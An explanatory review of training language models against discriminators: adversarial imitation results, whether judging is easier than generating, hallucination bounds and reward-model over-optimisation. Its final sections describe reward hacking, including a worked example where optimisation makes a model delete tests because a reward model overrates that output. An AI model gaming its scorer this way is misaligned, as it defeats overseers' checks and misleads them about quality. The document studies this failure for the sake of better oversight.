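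$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

If the only score is the generator's own log-probability, the expected update is the same as in behavioural cloning, so the generator learns nothing extra from contrasting the expert's answers with its own.

However, Swamy and colleagues got different results from the two routes when they tested them on preference data. They trained models to write summaries, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both routes. On the two-stage route, the generator wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the generator trained on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher than the direct route's.

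### Experiments with demonstrations

RARO, the method of Cai and colleagues, uses the critic described earlier, which compares an expert answer with a policy answer and can rate them as tied. The demonstrations contain questions and final answers but no reasoning. The policy, a Qwen2.5 model, can write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before it answers. Reinforcement learning trains both the policy and the critic.

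In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) present a method called RAL. A separate judge reads one answer at a time, without the generator's reasoning, and returns the probability that the answer came from the reference set. This probability is the reward for every correctly formatted answer. Both teams kept verifiers out of this training and used them to measure the results.

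| Task | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Trained against a discriminator | Trained with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers (Cai and colleagues) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems, 7-billion-parameter model (Cai and colleagues) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou and colleagues) | 0.5% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| Reaching a target number in code (Bou and colleagues) | 44.9% | 87.8% | 85.8% |
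| Molecular formulas from a text code for the structure (Bou and colleagues) | 94.5% | 81.6% | 67.9% |

(The figures for the code task are average scores, with partial credit for programs that have the right format but fail the test.)

The discriminator beat fine-tuning by a wide margin on four tasks and lost clearly on the fifth. It also beat the verifier in three cases. Bou and colleagues suggest a reason for the result on formulas. Their verifier returns only right or wrong, so the generator learns nothing from a question when every attempt fails, whereas the discriminator can still score some wrong answers above others. But they also trained the generator for longer with the discriminator than with the verifier, so these three results don't show that the discriminator gives the better reward.

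Both teams also tried writing tasks that have no verifier. GPT-5 preferred poems by Cai and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model to the human originals 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the fine-tuned version. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from their titles. Five AI judges, shown a real and a generated abstract, mistook the generated one for the real one 35% of the time, compared with 4% when a fine-tuned model wrote it. People with or studying for a biomedical PhD made the same mistake 55% of the time, but they did not assess the fine-tuned model.

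Wiliński and colleagues tested whether a discriminator can add anything after fine-tuning. Their method, PARED, trains a 3-billion-parameter chat model with rewards from a discriminator that receives only eight features of each answer. Another AI compared the trained model's answers with the original chat model's. The table gives the trained model's win rates, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
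|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Discriminator only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then discriminator | 85.8% | 65.5% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, the discriminator improved on fine-tuning but did not replace it. This result depends on the features, as the discriminator alone reached 84.6% when answer length was left out. The ranking of the methods also changed with the data. On another set of prompts, with demonstrations from a different AI, the discriminator alone reached 71.7%, the combination of the two 66.6% and fine-tuning alone 56.1%.

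Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, applied adversarial imitation to distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher's answers. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, whose users can see its text but not its probabilities. For one pass through the data, the student trained on the teacher's answers while the discriminator learned to score those answers above the student's. For two more passes, the student trained on the discriminator's scores while the discriminator kept learning.

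On the main test set, GPT-4o scored the 14-billion-parameter student at 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after adversarial training, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. The differences are small but consistent. Adversarial training beat fine-tuning for all five students on all four test sets, and human raters also preferred the adversarially trained students' answers in most comparisons. On one test set of unfamiliar questions, fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while adversarial training raised it to 50.4.

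### Better answers and the same optimum

These results are consistent with the theory that the two routes have the same best possible outcome. The demonstrations for the five tasks with verifiers contain correct answers, so a perfect imitator would score about 100% on each task, however it had learned. Scores of 40.7% and 54.4% show how far each method got with a particular model and amount of training. The theorems also compare generators that can represent the same policies, whereas a model that answers immediately cannot do the same things as one that reasons first.

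Correctness also differs from closeness to the expert, so a method can improve the answers by imitating less closely. In the earlier example, a generator that always writes the sound program b never produces insecure code, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert is 0.342 nats, compared with 0.078 for the original model. This may have happened in Wiliński and colleagues' experiments. The distance between the model's features and the demonstrations' fell by 69% when training started from the original chat model, but grew when training started from a fine-tuned model.

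Even with a shared optimum, the two training signals can differ greatly in strength during training. Suppose the expert never uses a certain word and the model uses it for one token in 200. Correcting this lowers the model's log-loss by only 0.005 nats per token, a small change next to a typical loss of a few nats. But 92% of the model's 500-token texts contain the word, so a discriminator that reads whole texts would detect it easily. Cloning would also remove the word eventually, but a reward based on whole texts gives a stronger signal to remove it.

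An experiment could refute the equivalence only if it gave both routes the same generator, with the same freedom to reason, trained each until it stopped improving, and compared the two resulting generators on new data by likelihood or distinguishability. None of the experiments with demonstrations did all of this. Swamy and colleagues came closer, using preferences. They measured their generators on the objective that both routes share, which is likelihood with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A round of two-stage training improved the directly trained generator on this measure too, without any new human data. Direct training had therefore not reached the optimum of its own objective, so the question is why two-stage training gets closer.

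### Reasoning that the demonstrations leave out

One explanation is that the expert's answers don't include the reasoning behind them. For a model that writes reasoning $z$ before its answer $y$, the probability of the answer is a sum over every possible line of reasoning:

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Suppose a model works carefully 10% of the time and is then right 90% of the time, and otherwise guesses and is right 1% of the time. Overall, it is right 9.9% of the time. If it worked carefully 90% of the time, it would be right 81.1% of the time. Fine-tuning on bare answers trains the model to answer at once, so it can improve only the guesses. A discriminator that scores final answers lets reinforcement learning strengthen whatever reasoning led to answers that scored well.

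Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' case against GANs for text relies on likelihood being easy to compute, which is no longer true here because nobody can add up all the lines of reasoning. Cai and colleagues show that adversarial training can get round this problem. With a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward $r_\phi$ satisfies $\log\pi^*(y) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r_\phi(y)/\beta - \log Z$. Differentiating the log-probability of the expert's answers with respect to the reward's weights $\phi$ gives

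$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(y)]\Big).$$

Following this gradient raises the reward for the expert's answers and lowers it for the generator's, which is what a discriminator learns to do. In this idealised form, adversarial training maximises likelihood and needs only samples of reasoning to do so. The working version departs from this derivation by using comparisons and ties.

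Varying the token limit tests this explanation. On the puzzle of making 24, the adversarially trained model scored 33.1% with 256 tokens, 40.9% with 512, 51.2% with 1,024 and 54.4% with 2,048. The fine-tuned model scored 40.7% at every limit, so it was better only at 256 tokens, where there was little room to reason.

The huge gap in multiplication probably has the same cause. Bou and colleagues switched off reasoning when they tested the fine-tuned model but let the other models reason first. The fine-tuned model, with only 0.6 billion parameters, therefore had to write an eight-digit product without any working, after training on just 20,000 of the 81 million possible questions. Because the comparison changes both the training method and whether the model may reason, we can't tell from it what the discriminator contributed. A model trained with the verifier and no discriminator reached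 93.8% accuracy. The fine-tuned model did best on molecular formulas, again without reasoning, which suggests that a model can learn this task without written working.

Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiment includes two methods that use reasoning but no discriminator.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the expert's answers | 42.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the answers plus explanations that the original model wrote for them | 48.6% |
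| Reinforcement learning, rewarded by the probability of the expert's answer after the model's reasoning | 49.3% |
| Adversarial training | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 66.2% |

Adding reasoning without a discriminator accounts for about 7 of the 15 points between fine-tuning and adversarial training. The other 8 may not all come from the discriminator, because one version of the reward in the third row is a pessimistic substitute for likelihood. It averages the logarithm of the answer's probability over the model's lines of reasoning, whereas true log-likelihood is the logarithm of the average probability. In the example of the careful worker and the guesser, this reward is −4.2 and the true log-likelihood is −2.3.

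The split between reasoning and the discriminator doesn't hold for the puzzle either, where fine-tuning with self-written explanations reached 12.5% and the probability-based reward 2.2%, both far below ordinary fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues suspect that the original model was too weak at the puzzle to write useful explanations.

### Training on the model's own outputs

A second explanation is that the generator learns from its own attempts, so unlike a cloned model it practises recovering from its mistakes. But a language model can't delete a token it has written, so it can recover only if it has room to write a correction. The models trained by Cai and colleagues corrected themselves in their reasoning, trying a combination of numbers, rejecting it and trying another, but the fine-tuned models did not. On such tasks, the first two explanations are hard to separate.

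Ye and colleagues provide a better test, because their students gave ordinary chat answers and both methods used three passes through the data. The missing reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage of adversarial training. The fine-tuned student's answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher's than the adversarially trained student's did, yet they scored lower. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning memorises local wording while adversarial training captures the teacher's overall style.

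But the two methods also behave differently when the student can't match the teacher. In a small simulation, Ye and colleagues used a teacher with several peaks and a student that could represent only one. Fine-tuning spread the student over all the peaks, while adversarial training concentrated it on the part it could match. Adversarial training might therefore improve answers by leaving out some of what the teacher does, rather than by giving the student practice in recovering from mistakes.

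Training on the model's own outputs is not enough by itself. Several teams used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains the generator on pairs of answers without a separate judge. They treated the expert's answer as the better one and the model's own as the worse. This reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems from 42.3% to 36.9% in Cai and colleagues' experiments. In Wiliński and colleagues' experiments, it raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 79.0% to 82.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the data for their two-stage route by adding new summaries that the generator wrote and the reward model ranked, but the win rate barely changed. The choice of scorer seems to matter more than the number of outputs.

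### A judge that is simpler than the task

Swamy and colleagues favour a third explanation. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding the route requires knowing the right turn at every junction. If a simple rule is enough to judge a task, a reward model may learn that rule from fewer examples than a generator needs to learn the task. Reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. They prove that, under conditions like those of their first theorem, the two-stage method finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the data. Direct training searches the whole set of policies, so with limited data it is more likely to settle on a worse one.

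This explanation is compatible with the equivalence theorem, because two networks of the same size can need different amounts of data to learn different functions. In the summarisation experiments, an ordinary reward model predicted people's choices on new pairs more accurately than one whose score had to be a sum of the generator's token log-probabilities, even though both started from the same network and trained on the same data. A reward model much smaller than the generator picked the best summary about as well as one the generator's size, which suggests that judging these summaries is fairly simple.

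If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is as complicated as generating. Swamy and colleagues tried two:

- For two-word summaries, there is almost no sequence of decisions to plan. The two-stage route improved the win rate by only about 1 point.
- For ordinary summaries, they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. A judge would have to know that human-written summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. The two-stage route brought no improvement.

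The ROUGE-L result is the stronger evidence. Shortening the summaries also removes most of the chances for early mistakes to affect later words, which should itself make training on a model's own outputs matter less. With ROUGE-L, early mistakes can still affect later words, yet the advantage still disappeared. Both tests concern preferences, however, so they support the explanation for demonstrations only by analogy.

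The experiments with demonstrations give mixed support. On the mathematics problems, Cai and colleagues expected checking an answer to be about as hard as finding it, but adversarial training still beat fine-tuning by 15 points. It helped that the critic sees the expert's answer next to the policy's and can recognise a match without solving the problem. The advantage also depended on how capable the critic was. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 41.3% with the full method, 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time and 35.9% when it gave its verdict without reasoning. Fine-tuning reached 35.7%, so removing either feature eliminated most of the advantage.

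Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator is the simplest, with 44 weights and a constant for each audience. Used alone, it did better than fine-tuning when there were 500 demonstrations and worse when there were 4,000, as one would expect if a simple discriminator needs fewer examples. But two of its eight features are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from a 27-billion-parameter model, which add knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. Rewarding the original chat model with the average of these two ratings, without a discriminator, gave a win rate of 72.4%, practically the same as the discriminator's 72.1%.

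After fine-tuning, the discriminator did help, reaching 85.8% against 73.8% for the ratings alone. With Gemma 3, a different chat model, the ratings alone did better after fine-tuning, at 75.9% against 61.8% for the discriminator. How much the demonstrations add to an outside judge's ratings therefore depends on the model.

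## Is judging a task easier than performing it?

Swamy and colleagues' explanation applies only where judging is simpler than generating. Much of the case for discriminators as overseers relies on the same condition, and Leike and colleagues' case for reward modelling also assumes it. Researchers call the difference between the two skills the generator-discriminator gap.

The gap in difficulty between judging a task and performing it depends on the task and on who judges. In some experiments, the same model answers and judges. In others, a more capable model judges, or the judge has information or tools that the generator lacked. A gap found in one of these arrangements may not appear in another, though people often treat the results as interchangeable.

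### Quick checks and slow ones

The usual intuition that judging is easier than performing comes from puzzles. In 3-SAT, the solver gets a list of clauses, such as "a is true, or f is false, or g is true", and has to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. With 100 letters there are $2^{100}$ combinations, about $10^{30}$. But anyone can check a proposed solution by reading the list once, and can reject it if a single clause fails.

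In the same puzzle, judging may be no easier than solving if the generator claims that no combination works. There may be no short proof to check, so the judge may have to rule out the combinations itself. Claims that something doesn't exist are often hard to check in this way. Calling a picture original is a claim that no earlier picture was its source, which is why the copied picture is so hard to catch.

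Other tasks take about as much work to check as to do. The obvious way to check the sum of two six-digit numbers is to add them again. A long argument may have a gap at any step, so a careful reader has to think through all of it, much as the writer did. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which breaking the judgement into smaller questions doesn't help. Judging a plan to solve climate change raises complicated economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

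### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders and colleagues also proposed a way to measure the gap. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, to estimate whether a summary has flaws, and to describe a flaw in words. One network learned all three jobs, so the judge and the generator had the same knowledge. The team then compared three quantities:

- Generation (G) is the average quality of a single answer.
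- Discrimination (D) is the average quality of the answer that the model picks from two of its own, using its estimate of whether each has flaws.
- Critique (C) is the average quality of the pick when the model writes a critique of each answer and a person decides which critique is more valid and severe.

Both answers in a pair respond to the same question, so the discriminator can't do well just by recognising which questions are hard.

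A short calculation shows what a positive difference between D and G means. Suppose a single answer is right with probability $a$. When exactly one of two answers is right, the discriminator picks it with probability $q$. Then

$$D - G = a^2 + 2a(1-a)q - a = a(1-a)(2q-1).$$

The difference is positive whenever $q$ is above one half. The model therefore only has to identify its own right answers more reliably than a coin flip would, which is a much weaker condition than judging being easy. The difference also depends on how often the generator is right. With $q=0.8$, it is 15 percentage points if the generator is right half the time, but less than 3 if it is right 5% of the time.

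Besides summaries, the team used four artificial tasks on which a program could determine the right answer and check the critiques.

| Task | What a critique has to contain | Discriminator better than a single answer? | Discriminator better than critiques? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Any flaw | Yes | Yes |
| 3-SAT | A clause that fails | Yes | Yes |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Yes | No |
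| Putting words in alphabetical order | A missing, extra or misplaced word | Yes | No |
| Two reading questions | The question with the wrong answer, and the right answer | Yes | No |

The exceptions in the third column were models that couldn't do the task at all. The formula predicts this, because a judge can't pick a right answer when all the answers are wrong.

The sign reverses on three tasks in the last column. For C, unlike D, a person or program that knows the truth checks each critique, so the model can guess at a flaw and leave the checker to discard the bad guesses. The reversal therefore doesn't show that explaining a flaw is easier than recognising one. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the discriminator would win on these tasks too if a model did the checking, but they did not test this.

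On summaries, the discriminator outperformed critiques by about the same margin for large models as for small ones. The models seem to use knowledge about flaws that they don't put into words. However, some of that knowledge may be a shortcut. A discriminator could recognise a worker's writing style and estimate the quality from that worker's record, without finding anything wrong in the text.

### One model judging its own answers

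These discriminators had a lot of training in judging, including 100,000 labelled examples for the artificial tasks. Most later experiments instead prompted general-purpose models to judge, and found a smaller advantage or none.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on two tasks, answering questions from 13 datasets and choosing the right answer from a list. On ten of the datasets, at least one model did better than people at answering but worse than people at choosing. Because this compares models with people, a model could show this pattern and still be more accurate at choosing than at answering.

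*Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, published the same year by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, opens with an example in which ChatGPT answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8 but then said "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. GPT-4's answers and its verdicts on them agreed 76% of the time. Fine-tuning a smaller model, Alpaca-30B, on cases where answer and verdict agreed raised its consistency from 60% to 93%, and across six tasks this training improved both the answers and the verdicts. But a model can be consistent and still judge badly, since a judge that always agreed with the generator would never catch a mistake.

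*Self-[In]Correct* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured something close to D minus G without special training. Models wrote several answers to each question and then chose one. The researchers subtracted the average accuracy of all the answers from the accuracy of the chosen ones. Across four tasks, covering mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, the models were not reliably better at choosing than at generating. In terms of the formula, $q$ was often close to one half.

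Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?*, had each of two models answer questions and then judge its own answers. Every question came with a passage as the only source of information, so that differences in what a model remembers would not affect the comparison. Generation was more accurate than judging on three of four benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

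A possible reason is that the models made little use of the passage when judging. They gave it only a third to a fifth as much attention as when they answered, and they also gave little attention to the answer they were judging. Attention here means the weights a network puts on different parts of its input, which are an imperfect guide to what it uses. Judging also has little advantage over answering in this task, because both require finding the same sentence in the passage. Training did not improve the two skills together. After fine-tuning for generation, the models accepted too many answers, and fine-tuning for judging made their own answers worse.

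A judge that is less accurate than the generator can still be useful as a filter, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a filter would help. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A judge that approved every answer would give the right verdict 80% of the time. A judge that approved 64 of the 80 right answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones would give the right verdict only 76% of the time, but 89% of the answers it approved would be right.

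### A lower bound on generation errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect judging outputs and generating them with a theorem. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$, and assume that the training data contain only valid outputs. They then turn the generator into a classifier, which calls an output valid if the generator gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. They test the classifier on an even mix of valid outputs from the data and randomly chosen errors.

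Let $\text{err}$ be the share of the generator's outputs that are errors, and $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures how well calibrated the generator is, as the difference between the share of its outputs and the share of the training data that lie above the threshold. Training on log-probability tends to keep $\delta$ small, because if the shares differed, multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor and then rescaling the whole distribution to sum to one would improve the fit to the data.

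The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately:

1. The classifier may accept an error. Each possible error makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the generator produces an accepted one with a probability above $1/|E|$. So these errors are at least twice as common in the generator's outputs as in the test.
2. The classifier may reject valid outputs. If a share $b$ of the training data lies below the threshold, these mistakes make up $b/2$ of the test. The generator then puts at least $b-\delta$ of its own probability below the threshold. At most $|V|/|E|$ of that can go to valid outputs, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

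Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

Birthdays make a good example, with one right date and 364 wrong ones for each person. (For questions, the theorem uses the number of valid and wrong answers to each question in place of $|V|$ and $|E|$.) Suppose a model has learned 80% of the birthdays and gives every date a probability of 1/365 for everyone else. The threshold is 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date for the people whose birthdays the model doesn't know, including the right one. Those right dates make up 10% of the test. The shares above the threshold are 80% for both the model and the data, so $\delta=0$, and the bound is

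$$2\times0.1 - \tfrac{1}{364} \approx 19.7\%.$$

The model's actual error rate is $0.2\times364/365$, or 19.9%.

A developer can estimate the missing 20% from the training data. The share of examples that appear exactly once approximates the probability that the next example will be new, by an argument that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

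Much of the factor of 2 comes from how the two tests work, so it doesn't show that generating is twice as hard as judging. Someone who guesses gets half of the classification test wrong but almost every birthday wrong, because there are so many wrong dates. For multiple-choice questions with $C$ options and one right answer, the factor for the best classifier of this kind is $2(1-1/C)$. With two options the factor is 1, so the bound no longer implies that generating is harder.

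The theorem also works in only one direction. A calibrated model that can't distinguish valid outputs from errors will make errors, but a poorly calibrated model can distinguish them well and still generate badly. Suppose a model gives the right birthday half the time and spreads the other half evenly over the 364 wrong dates. Each wrong date has a probability of about 0.0014, below the threshold of 0.0027, so the classifier is perfect even though half of the model's answers are wrong. Discarding every answer below the threshold would leave only right ones.

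Discarding answers also helps with the birthdays that the first model never learned, because the classifier rejects every date and the system can then say "I don't know". A model that did this by itself would make no errors, which the theorem allows because $\delta$ would be 0.2. But while a model can sometimes tell that it lacks knowledge, it can't find the right date by judging, since all 365 look the same to it.

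None of this conflicts with Bandyopadhyay's results. The theorem is about a classifier that reads the generator's probabilities and has to detect random errors. A chat model judging its own answer is a different kind of judge, and has to detect errors it already treated as plausible when it generated the answer.

### Using a stronger judge

If a model judges its own work poorly, developers can have a more capable model judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that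 the researcher preferred.

Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing on 92 pairs would usually give between 40% and 60% agreement, and all the other models fell within that range. Most of them were newer than Opus 4.6, so being more capable in general was not enough to judge an older model's proposals well. For example, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

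Some of the failures occurred because the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, which they had been told not to do. This happened when both proposals responded to the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Across models, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points when Baig and colleagues left the question out. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the order of the two proposals was reversed.

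Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest, but the other models did not improve consistently with more reasoning.

The comparison with people is less clear than it looks. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. But before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. A commenter calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion.

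The labels also record researchers' preferences, which may not match how the research would have turned out. Nobody scored the judging models on their own proposals, so the experiment can't show whether they are better at writing proposals or at judging them. It does show that a stronger model is not necessarily a good judge where experts find judging hard.

When models misjudge research plans, they tend to be too lenient. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether they can separate sound proposals from unsound ones. On 327 proposals, models with a standard prompt approved about 65% of the unsound ones. This figure was almost the same whether the labels came from the machine learning conference ICLR or from experts who read only the proposals. With a harsher prompt, the models rejected about 85% of the unsound proposals, but their overall score, which counts mistakes on sound and unsound proposals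 equally, rose only from 48.7% to 56.6%. The harsher prompt therefore made the models stricter much more than it made them better at telling the two groups apart.

### Giving the judge more to work with

A judge can also gain an advantage from help or information. In one of Saunders and colleagues' experiments, some people wrote summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw and others tried to find it. They found it 27% of the time without help and 45% of the time when they had eight critiques from a model to read. The share of their criticisms that the summary's author considered valid hardly changed, from 73% to 71%, so the extra criticisms were not just invalid ones.

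The critiques also helped people find flaws in ordinary model-written summaries. People found something to criticise in 54% of these summaries unaided and in 78% with critiques. The same model wrote both the summaries and the critiques, so a model can help people find flaws in its own work even when it doesn't avoid those flaws while writing.

A judge may need training as well as information. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether models can predict which of two research ideas worked better, using pairs whose results are already known. It reports that general-purpose models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. A model fine-tuned for the task, with the same tool, reached 64.4% and clearly beat human experts. It also reached 63.6% on unpublished projects, whose results it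 could not have looked up. The general-purpose models had access to the same papers, so the fine-tuned model's advantage came from training in how to use them.

The most useful information for a judge is often the answer itself, which Cai and colleagues gave their critic. A judge that runs a program's tests also learns things that are hard to see from the code. But the judge has this advantage only while the generator lacks the same information. If the generator can run the tests as it works, it will fix the failures they reveal, and the judge will have to find the remaining mistakes some other way.

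### Tasks that favour judging

Judging helps most when the generator is right only some of the time and a short piece of evidence is enough to show whether an answer is right. For example, if a model solves a puzzle in 5% of its attempts, 90 attempts and an exact check are enough to find a correct solution with 99% probability.

An inexact check is much less useful when correct solutions are rare, for the same reason that most alerts about rare harms are false. If the judge also accepts 5% of the wrong solutions, only about half of the solutions it accepts are correct, however many attempts the model makes. Puzzles, formal proofs and reversible calculations can be checked almost exactly, but research proposals are much harder to judge because no short check exists and experts often disagree.

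Many tasks fall in between because rejecting an answer is easier than approving it. A reviewer can show that a program is insecure with one successful attack, but a hundred failed attacks don't prove that a program is secure. Similarly, finding the source is enough to show that a picture was copied, and finding one false step is enough to reject an argument. On such tasks, a judge can give strong grounds for rejecting an output, but its approval means only that it found nothing wrong.

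Judging has little advantage over performing the task when the check repeats the work, as with addition or finding an answer in a passage, though a second check can still catch careless mistakes. It also has little advantage when the model lacks a fact that it cannot work out by reasoning, though the model may be able to recognise that it lacks the fact. To do better in either case, the judge needs a source of information that the generator did not use.

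## What happens to a discriminator when a model is trained against it

A discriminator can score a model's current outputs accurately and still be a poor training target, because training changes the outputs. The discriminator has learned from a limited range of examples, so its scores for outputs outside that range are unreliable, and some will be too high. Reinforcement learning pushes the model towards high scores, so it tends to find the overrated outputs and make them common. The score then keeps rising while the quality people care about falls, which is called over-optimisation.

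The bug-fixing answers from before show how suddenly this can happen. The reward model gives 0 to the insecure program a, 1.39 to the sound program b and 2.77 to the better solution c. Suppose these scores are right, but the original model also deletes the tests (answer d) once in a million attempts. The reward model never encountered d in training and happens to give it a score of 10, although its true value is 0. The earlier formula for training with a KL penalty then gives these results:

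| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Probability of d | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0001% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.008% | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 2.19 | 2.14 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 9.23 | 0.27 |

As $\beta$ falls to 1, training more than doubles the true value, and the score stays almost exactly right. Halving $\beta$ again, to 0.5, ruins the model while the score quadruples. Testing the reward model on the original model's outputs would give little warning of this, because the output d appears only once in a million samples.

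### The rise and fall of the true score

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had this model label pairs of answers, then trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimised the generator against one of these trained models, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the best of $n$ samples.

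Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised generator and the original. The change in the true score, $R$, followed

$$R_{\text{best of }n} = d\,(\alpha - \kappa d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \kappa \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/2\kappa$, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$ (about 10 nats).

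More data and larger reward models both improved the true score. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from training but did not over-optimise more, as its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early and did not raise the true score reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

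Random errors in the learned score can't explain the fall in the true score. If the learned score were the true score plus independent noise, and both were normally distributed with equal variance, the true score would still rise, by half as much as the learned one. For it to fall, the scorer must be wrong in some other way, for example about outputs unlike those it learned from. In a post about the work, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the researchers predict that repeatedly retraining the reward model would reduce this other kind of error but not the random kind.

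### What later work has added

The same curve appears when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, where it describes how a model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, changes with KL divergence. Correcting for answer length did not stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

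Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best of $N$ such answers is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ better than a typical one. Since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about the rest, no way of using them can gain more than about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$. A second bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, applies to any generator that stays within $K$ nats of the original.

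If every comparison is relevant to the prompt, the first limit is 4.45$\sigma$ for 10,000 comparisons and 5.39$\sigma$ for a million, so a hundred times more data raises it by only about a fifth. The two limits meet at a KL divergence of about 10 nats for 10,000 comparisons and 14.5 for a million. Beyond that point, more optimisation can't raise the limit on true quality, but it can still exploit the scorer's errors. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, the formula accounted for 97–99% of the variation.

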